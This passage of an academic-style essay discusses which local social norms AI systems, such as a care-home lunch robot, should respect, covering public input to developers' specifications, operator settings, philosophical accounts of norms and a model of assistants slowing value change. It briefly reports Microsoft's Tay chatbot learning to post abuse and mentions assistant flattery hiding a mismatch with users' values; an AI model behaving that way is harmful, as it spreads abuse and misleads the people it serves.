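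OpenAI's 2025 survey has the same limitation. Participants in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to each of a series of prompts, and OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model that applied its Model Spec. The rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time, and the disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI adopted some of the changes these results suggested and rejected or postponed others after an internal review, but it didn't check the final proposals with the participants.

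All the participants had to be able to read English, and Huang and colleagues screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. OpenAI had earlier funded several outside teams to try democratic methods, and some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others. Most of the teams had serious difficulty reaching people with poor access to technology. Many care home residents would be hard to reach for the same reason.

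### Giving the home a say

Developers could run such a process separately in each community. Huang and colleagues insist that anyone using their method specify which public it is for, and they recommend more explanation and more time for deliberation where people know little about AI. OpenAI has suggested that future work could produce several sets of defaults, each reflecting different values. Separate defaults might be practical for countries or professions. But training a separate model for each of 10,000 homes would be expensive, and software can't find reliable opinion groups among only 20 residents.

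Keeping one model and letting each operator add instructions is much cheaper. GPT-5.6 Sol's results in NormGym suggest this works fairly well once somebody can state the norm.

Economic theory supports giving the home this power. No contract covers everything, so someone must decide what it leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a result that this authority should go to the party whose decisions outside the contract have more effect on the value the two create together. For the serving order, that is surely the home. For how the robot's arm behaves near a resident's face, the company's decisions matter more.

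The same literature distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is the ability to get one's choice carried out. If the robot's settings page offers only "nearest first" and "order of arrival", the manager of Home B has the right to choose the serving order but can't choose the one his residents want. A free-text box would solve this. Operator settings move the decision closer to the residents, but the manager still makes it, and he may prefer a quick lunch to a polite one.

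There are good reasons for the developer to keep some control. If a robot hurts someone, the public needs to know who is responsible, and that is easier to establish when one company has set and published the limits than when thousands of managers have each adjusted them. Some dangers are also visible only to the developer. OpenAI says its internal review considered risks that individual participants couldn't see in the examples they ranked, such as whether a more permissive rule would enable large-scale manipulation. A carer who works in both homes also needs the emergency stop to do the same thing in each.

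These reasons have little to do with the norms about lunch. The developer knows less about Home B than anyone who eats there, suffers little when its robot offends them, and isn't accountable to anyone they elected. Korinek and Balwit warn that even a perfectly altruistic developer would become a dictator if it misjudged what society wanted, or if society changed its mind, and that this is a serious risk without a democratic process to correct it.

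Developers have the strongest claim to set the objective when a mistake could cause serious harm and the right answer is the same in every home. The people affected have the better claim when answers differ between homes and mistakes are easy to fix. Korinek and Balwit also observe that small groups agree more easily than large ones. A country may never agree on who should be served first, but 20 people who eat together every day probably already have.

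## Which local norms a system should respect

Even if the residents of Home B all agree that the eldest eats first, their agreement doesn't by itself show that the robot should follow the rule, because people can also agree on cruel rules. Before deciding which customs a system should respect, a developer needs some idea of why any custom deserves respect.

### An empty road and a borrowed barbecue

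One practical reason to respect a local norm is coordination, which David Lewis saw as the purpose of conventions. If the robot serves residents in order of arrival while the carers serve them by age, residents will argue over plates, even though arrival order would have worked well if everybody had adopted it.

This reason doesn't apply when there is nothing to coordinate. Valentini, in *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, describes how her German father-in-law stopped at a red light late one night, with no car, pedestrian or speed camera in sight. If he ought to have stopped, safety and coordination can't be the reason. She expects many Germans to say he did the right thing and most southern Italians to disagree, so she treats the case as fairly weak evidence. She also points out that stopping at red lights would be just as safe if it were merely a habit,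 so the "ought" in the norm adds nothing to the argument from safety.

Norms also create expectations, which it may be wrong to disappoint. Valentini (2024), in *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?*, tests this idea with a waiter who knows that a certain customer never tips. The customer disappoints nobody by leaving nothing, yet the norm still requires a tip. Awkwardly, the idea also implies that if the robot in Home B spends a year serving whoever is nearest, it will no longer be doing anything wrong, because the residents will have stopped expecting it to do otherwise. They may still think that it *ought* to serve the eldest first, which is Bicchieri's normative expectation, but then we need to know why their opinion should count.

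Valentini argues in *Morality and Socially Constructed Norms* (2023) that respecting a norm is a way of respecting the people who uphold it. In her account, a norm exists when enough people in a setting believe in a requirement and firmly intend it to serve as a general standard, and everyone knows this. She calls this intention a commitment and says that people express who they are through their commitments. Someone who breaks the norm therefore disregards something its supporters have made their own. Valentini concludes that we are obligated to respect other people's commitments if they are authentic and morally permissible and respecting them doesn't burden us too much. Other considerations can override this obligation, and it is stronger the more central the commitment is to people's sense of themselves.

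This explains some cases that the other two reasons can't. In one of Valentini's examples, a family on a campsite uses their neighbours' barbecue while the neighbours are out for the day, then puts everything back in order. Nobody loses anything or even notices, but it still seems wrong. Similarly, if the robot in Home B doesn't use the left-hand door, it disrupts nothing, but it ignores what the residents want for their own dining room. A robot probably has no moral duties itself, so the obligation would fall on the company and the manager who put it there.

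Valentini's account also excludes some norms that Bicchieri's includes, such as an age order that everyone privately thinks is silly but believes the others approve of. For Valentini, this norm is in some sense an illusion, because nobody believes in it. The robot would have a reason to follow it to avoid a scene, but not out of respect. People frown at violations whether or not they believe in the norm, so a robot that learns from sanctions can't tell the difference, and someone would have to ask the residents privately.

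*Must I Honor Your Convictions?* (2024) raises doubts about whether we have any duty to honour other people's convictions, and about whether Valentini has given informative conditions for such a duty. The second doubt matters more to a designer because Valentini lets readers supply their own account of what is morally permissible, which is usually the hardest part of judging a disputed custom. A sceptic can also deny that the family with the barbecue did anything wrong.

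On an ordinary day in Home B, all three reasons favour serving the eldest first, so a developer can often act without choosing between them. None of them requires moral relativism, the view that a practice is right for a group because the group accepts it. Each rests on a principle that is supposed to hold everywhere, and only the local facts differ. In the same way, the duty to keep promises requires different things of people who have promised different things. Valentini explicitly denies that acceptance makes a norm morally valid, and gives the example of a slave society that publicly accepts the rules of slavery.

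### A home that serves men first

Suppose a third care home, Home C, serves all the men before any of the women. There is enough food for everyone, but the women wait ten minutes longer and their soup is lukewarm. The custom prevents pushing, everybody expects it, and many residents support it, including some of the women.

Valentini's conditions might still rule it out. She discusses women in South Asia who support norms that put their husbands' and sons' nutritional needs before their own. Several commentators regard this support as coerced, because it develops under oppressive relations between men and women. One test of authenticity is whether people would still support the norm on reflection and without any threat of sanctions. Some women in Home C might pass that test, but the custom would also have to be morally permissible. Valentini's clear cases of impermissible commitments include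 two that deny people's equal standing: an apprentice baker's refusal to sell rolls to ethnic minorities, and a caste rule against contact with people of higher rank.

Home B also ranks people by something they can't choose, but its residents move up as they grow older, whereas a woman in Home C will never eat first. That makes Home C's custom harder to defend, though its supporters could reply that many people elsewhere see no harm in "ladies first".

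A developer could try to settle such cases in advance by giving the robot a fixed set of moral principles that no local norm can override. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, argues that any system that learns norms needs moral guard rails of this kind. His main example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Within a day it was posting abuse, and Microsoft took it down. In Olson's view, a system that learns right and wrong only from data will be ethical only if it happens to get ethical data. He wants the system to separate what a population thinks people should do from its own judgment of what they should do. A robot in Home C would then learn "men first" as a fact about the residents without adopting it.

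Olson also proposes a test for this, based on questionnaires that psychologists give to children. The designer trains the system on ordinary examples, then on a second set with the judgements reversed, and compares its answers before and after the second set. Its answers about conventions should change, but its answers about moral wrongs should not. For example, the lunch robot should learn from the second set that the youngest eats first, but not that people may hit one another in coffee shops. Olson reports no results for the test.

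Before running the test on "men first", somebody has to label it as either a convention or a moral wrong. Olson accepts as serious the objection that the system's first principles rest only on the authority of whoever encodes them, much as commandments rest on the authority of God. He replies that the principles should be extremely abstract, so that they depend less on any one society's outlook. But an abstract principle may not decide the case. Home C's men could agree that everyone has equal worth and still insist that the serving order is only a courtesy. The rule "Never rank people by sex" would decide it, but would also forbid "ladies first". If the company added age to the rule, it would forbid Home B's custom too. A floor that settles more cases therefore reflects more of the opinions of the people who chose it.

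Some philosophers of AI have borrowed a different approach from John Rawls. They look for principles that people with different moralities could each accept for their own reasons, instead of trying to find the true morality. Human rights are the usual example, since religious believers, utilitarians and others all endorse them on different grounds. Rawls also asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Someone who didn't know whether she would be a man or a woman in Home C would have little reason to choose "men first". She might accept Home B's order, since she could hope to become the eldest.

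This method assumes that people are free and equal, and a committed defender of Home C's custom may reject that assumption. The principles that people do agree on can also be too vague to apply. In 2019 Anna Jobin and colleagues compared 84 documents on AI ethics and found that they converged on five principles, including justice and fairness, but differed substantially over what the principles meant and whom they applied to. Voting would avoid the vagueness, but if Home C has 12 men and 8 women, the men can outvote the women and keep eating first.

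In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) doubt that people would ever agree on one morality, however long they reasoned together. They treat disagreement as permanent and ask how people can live together despite it. They recommend that AI systems fit their context and keep adapting, that communities be able to customise them, and that authority over them be divided among several bodies. In Home C, the robot would follow the custom by default, and a woman who objected could complain to a residents' council, a regulator or a court.

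They also reject the distinction that Olson's test relies on. In their view, we can't tell from inside our own culture which of our rules other cultures would share, and they cite a review that found the psychologists' results don't hold across cultures. They deny that "anything goes", because societies can still condemn extreme acts such as war crimes. But they regard such limits as practical tools for protecting coexistence, not timeless truths.

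A dining room can be peaceful without being fair, though. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that stability can come from coercion, or from powerful people upholding a system that benefits them. If the women of Home C have given up complaining, the robot will find no conflict to manage. One of their examples of coercion is the federal enforcement of desegregation in the United States after *Brown v. Board of Education*, in which an outside authority overrode an unjust local norm that managing disagreement locally wouldn't have overturned.

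These approaches work better together. A short list of fixed prohibitions suits the most serious harms, such as withholding food or medicine, where moral outlooks differ least. For most other customs, local choice is reasonable if the people it disadvantages can appeal to someone outside the group. Home C's custom falls between these, and discrimination law would probably forbid it in many countries. Where the law allowed it, the company could still decline to offer a "men first" setting, but it should say that this is its own moral choice. The residents could still keep the custom by having people carry the plates.

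### Whose norm counts on a Sunday

Even a morally harmless norm can conflict with another. Suppose families visit Home B for lunch on Sundays. The residents expect the eldest to eat first. The staff want to start with Mr Khan, who needs help eating and takes the longest. One visiting family believes guests should always eat before their hosts.

Moral agreement wouldn't remove all such conflicts. Baum (2025), in *Disentangling AI Alignment*, imagines that everyone accepts one correct moral theory and that engineers build it into household robots. The Jones family sends its robot to do the weekly shopping, but the robot leaves to build wells because, under the theory, it should be helping the world's poorest people. Morality, law, social convention and the user's wishes can require different things, and Baum thinks it isn't obvious that morality should always override the rest.

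The most familiar rule for choosing between norms is to follow the custom of the place. We take off our shoes in someone else's house because they decide how to run it. By this rule, the eldest eats first on Sunday, and the visitors adapt. But Home B is both the residents' home and the staff's workplace, so both groups can say that the place is theirs. The town and country around it also have their own customs. In practice, the person who controls the building may decide which customs count.

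If the robot's role determines which norm applies, it follows the staff's rule and starts with Mr Khan. Professional norms often reflect knowledge that outsiders lack, such as who is likely to choke, but they can also serve the professionals' own interests. Supper may be at five only because the kitchen shift ends at six, and a robot that treated that rule as a professional standard would be enforcing the staff's convenience.

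Perhaps a norm should govern only people who have consented to it. That would protect visitors, who don't consent to a home's norms just by walking in. But some residents moved to Home B because no other home had a place, and others have dementia and can't give meaningful consent. And if a custom needs everyone's agreement, a single newcomer can end it by refusing.

The robot could also weigh what each person stands to lose. Mr Khan could lose a hot meal and the eldest her standing in the house, while the guests would lose very little. This seems the fairest rule, but somebody has to decide which losses count. If offence counts, a man in Home C who resents waiting for women has a claim too. If it doesn't, the eldest in Home B loses only a few minutes. Leibo and colleagues describe a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. The refusal affects the couple, and an order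 to bake the cake would affect the baker, so counting the people involved doesn't settle the dispute.

The choice of rule depends partly on why norms deserve respect. If they deserve it because they help people coordinate, the system should follow the custom of the place, since a room works best with one rule. On Valentini's view, it should favour the people to whom the norm matters most, provided their commitment is permissible. On Sunday, it would be sensible for the robot to serve Mr Khan first, because he has a practical need, and then follow the residents' order. Once somebody has ranked the norms, a method like Kasenberg and Scheutz's can apply the ranking. The robot may not need a ranking for the visiting family, because it can serve guests first at their table without changing the order for anyone else.

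### Assistants that hold people back

A robot can also affect how norms change. In Home C, a human carer might one day serve a woman first and notice that nobody minds. A robot that has learned to serve men first never does this, and every lunch it serves confirms what the residents expect. A robot that ignores a home's custom may gradually erode it, which would be welcome in Home C but a loss in Home B.

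*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the first danger, in which personal assistants learn their users' values and influence them in turn. Most of the simulations have 1,000 people, each with an assistant. A list of 60 numbers, V, represents a person's values, and a second list, M, is the assistant's estimate of them. A third list, E, represents the values that would serve the person best under current social conditions. Forty of the numbers in E are the same for everybody, and the other twenty are specific to the person's group. E drifts slowly and sometimes jumps.

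At each step, the assistant moves its estimate part of the way towards the person's current values:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ)·M(t) + λ·V(t)

The person's values then change for four reasons:

V(t+1) = V(t) + random exploration + w_soc·(neighbours' average − V(t)) + w_learn·(E(t) − V(t)) + α·(M(t) − V(t))

People thus drift at random, copy their neighbours, learn from experience what works, and move towards their assistant's model of them. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but in the equation it measures how strongly the assistant influences its user. Because M is an average of the person's past values, the assistant always pulls them back towards those values.

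The utility of values x is u(x) = exp(−β·‖x − E‖²), which falls as x gets further from E. People delegate to the assistant with probability P = exp(−γ·‖V − M‖²), so they use it less when its estimate of their values, M, is further from their values, V. The assistant acts on M when it acts for them, so total utility is (1 − P)·u(V) + P·u(M).

If there is one person and one assistant, and E drifts at a steady speed, the person ends up (α + λ)/(λ·w_learn) steps behind. The table applies this and two related calculations to the model's default rates, λ = 0.1 and w_learn = 0.05. The last column uses an extension in which social conditions also respond to people's average values, here at a rate of 0.05.

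| Assistant's influence (α) | Steps behind a steady drift | Steps to close two-thirds of the gap after a sudden change | Speed of social change, as a share of the outside drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | about 20 | 1/2 |
| 0.1 (default) | 40 | about 45 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 120 | about 130 | 1/7 |

Tomašev and colleagues call the slowdown in the last column "double stagnation". Assistants make people change more slowly, so the institutions that respond to those people also change more slowly.

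Users get little warning of this. The assistant's estimate stays 10 steps behind the user's values whatever α is, so the estimate seems equally accurate to someone 20 steps behind and someone 120 steps behind. At the default drift speed, people would delegate to the assistant 99.8 per cent of the time. Flattery makes this worse if it hides the mismatch.

Tomašev and colleagues prove that, under a steady drift, the total error always rises with α, so any fixed positive level of influence adds to the error. This is less surprising given that the equations only allow the assistant to pull people backwards. In one simulation with a large shock, they describe a strongly influenced population as trapped. But the basic equations imply a slow recovery, and the simulation stopped 120 steps after the shock, which is too early to tell whether people were stuck or needed more time.

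Strong ties between people instead make groups converge. If one group does best at +1 and another at −1, and everyone copies everyone else, both end up near 0, which suits neither. In a further extension, a single set of values from the developer makes communities converge in a similar way, even if they have little contact with one another.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest reducing α whenever a person's values are far from E, and making the assistant update its estimate faster. In their simulation, this lets people adapt and keeps the assistant from pulling them back later. But a real assistant can't observe E, so it would need a substitute, such as signs that a user's habits no longer work well.

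The model's most serious limit is that change towards E always counts as an improvement. Suppose Home C is moving towards equal treatment, while a new manager in Home A wants to serve residents who pay more before the rest. An assistant that slowed both changes would do harm in Home C and good in Home A, but both delays would count as losses in the model. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that attachment to older values could protect people when human rights are under attack. The model also gives everyone an assistant with the same settings and leaves out births and deaths, although norms often change as one generation replaces another.

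### Keeping norms and values in balance

*Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring how well a group's norms fit its members' values. The two are in equilibrium when members can follow the norms while acting on their values. When they can't, the organisation can revise the norms, or members can reconsider their values.

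This requires better measures than a count of violations. Perfect compliance in Home C could mean that the women agree with the custom or that they are afraid of causing a scene. Ajmeri and colleagues want measures that distinguish these cases and track disagreement for individuals, for groups and over time. One broken rule may mean nothing, but repeated violations and complaints suggest that the norm is a poor fit. Ajmeri and colleagues also suggest letting members test a norm with small, low-risk violations that they can justify. For example, a carer in Home C could serve one woman first on her birthday and see how people react.

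The speed at which norms change also matters, because people stop trusting norms that change much more slowly than conditions and don't know what to expect when norms change too fast. If the robot in Home B adopted a new serving order after every complaint, the residents would have no settled order. Ajmeri and colleagues also want to find two tipping points, one where changing values should trigger a revision of a norm, and one where a norm has lasted long enough to change people's values. Their proposal is a research agenda, and they haven't built or tested such a system.

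Equilibrium is also an incomplete goal. Ajmeri and colleagues accept that some rebellion and disobedience may be desirable, but they count influencing members' values as one way to restore equilibrium. Home C could therefore reach equilibrium either by changing its serving order or by persuading the women that men ought to eat first.
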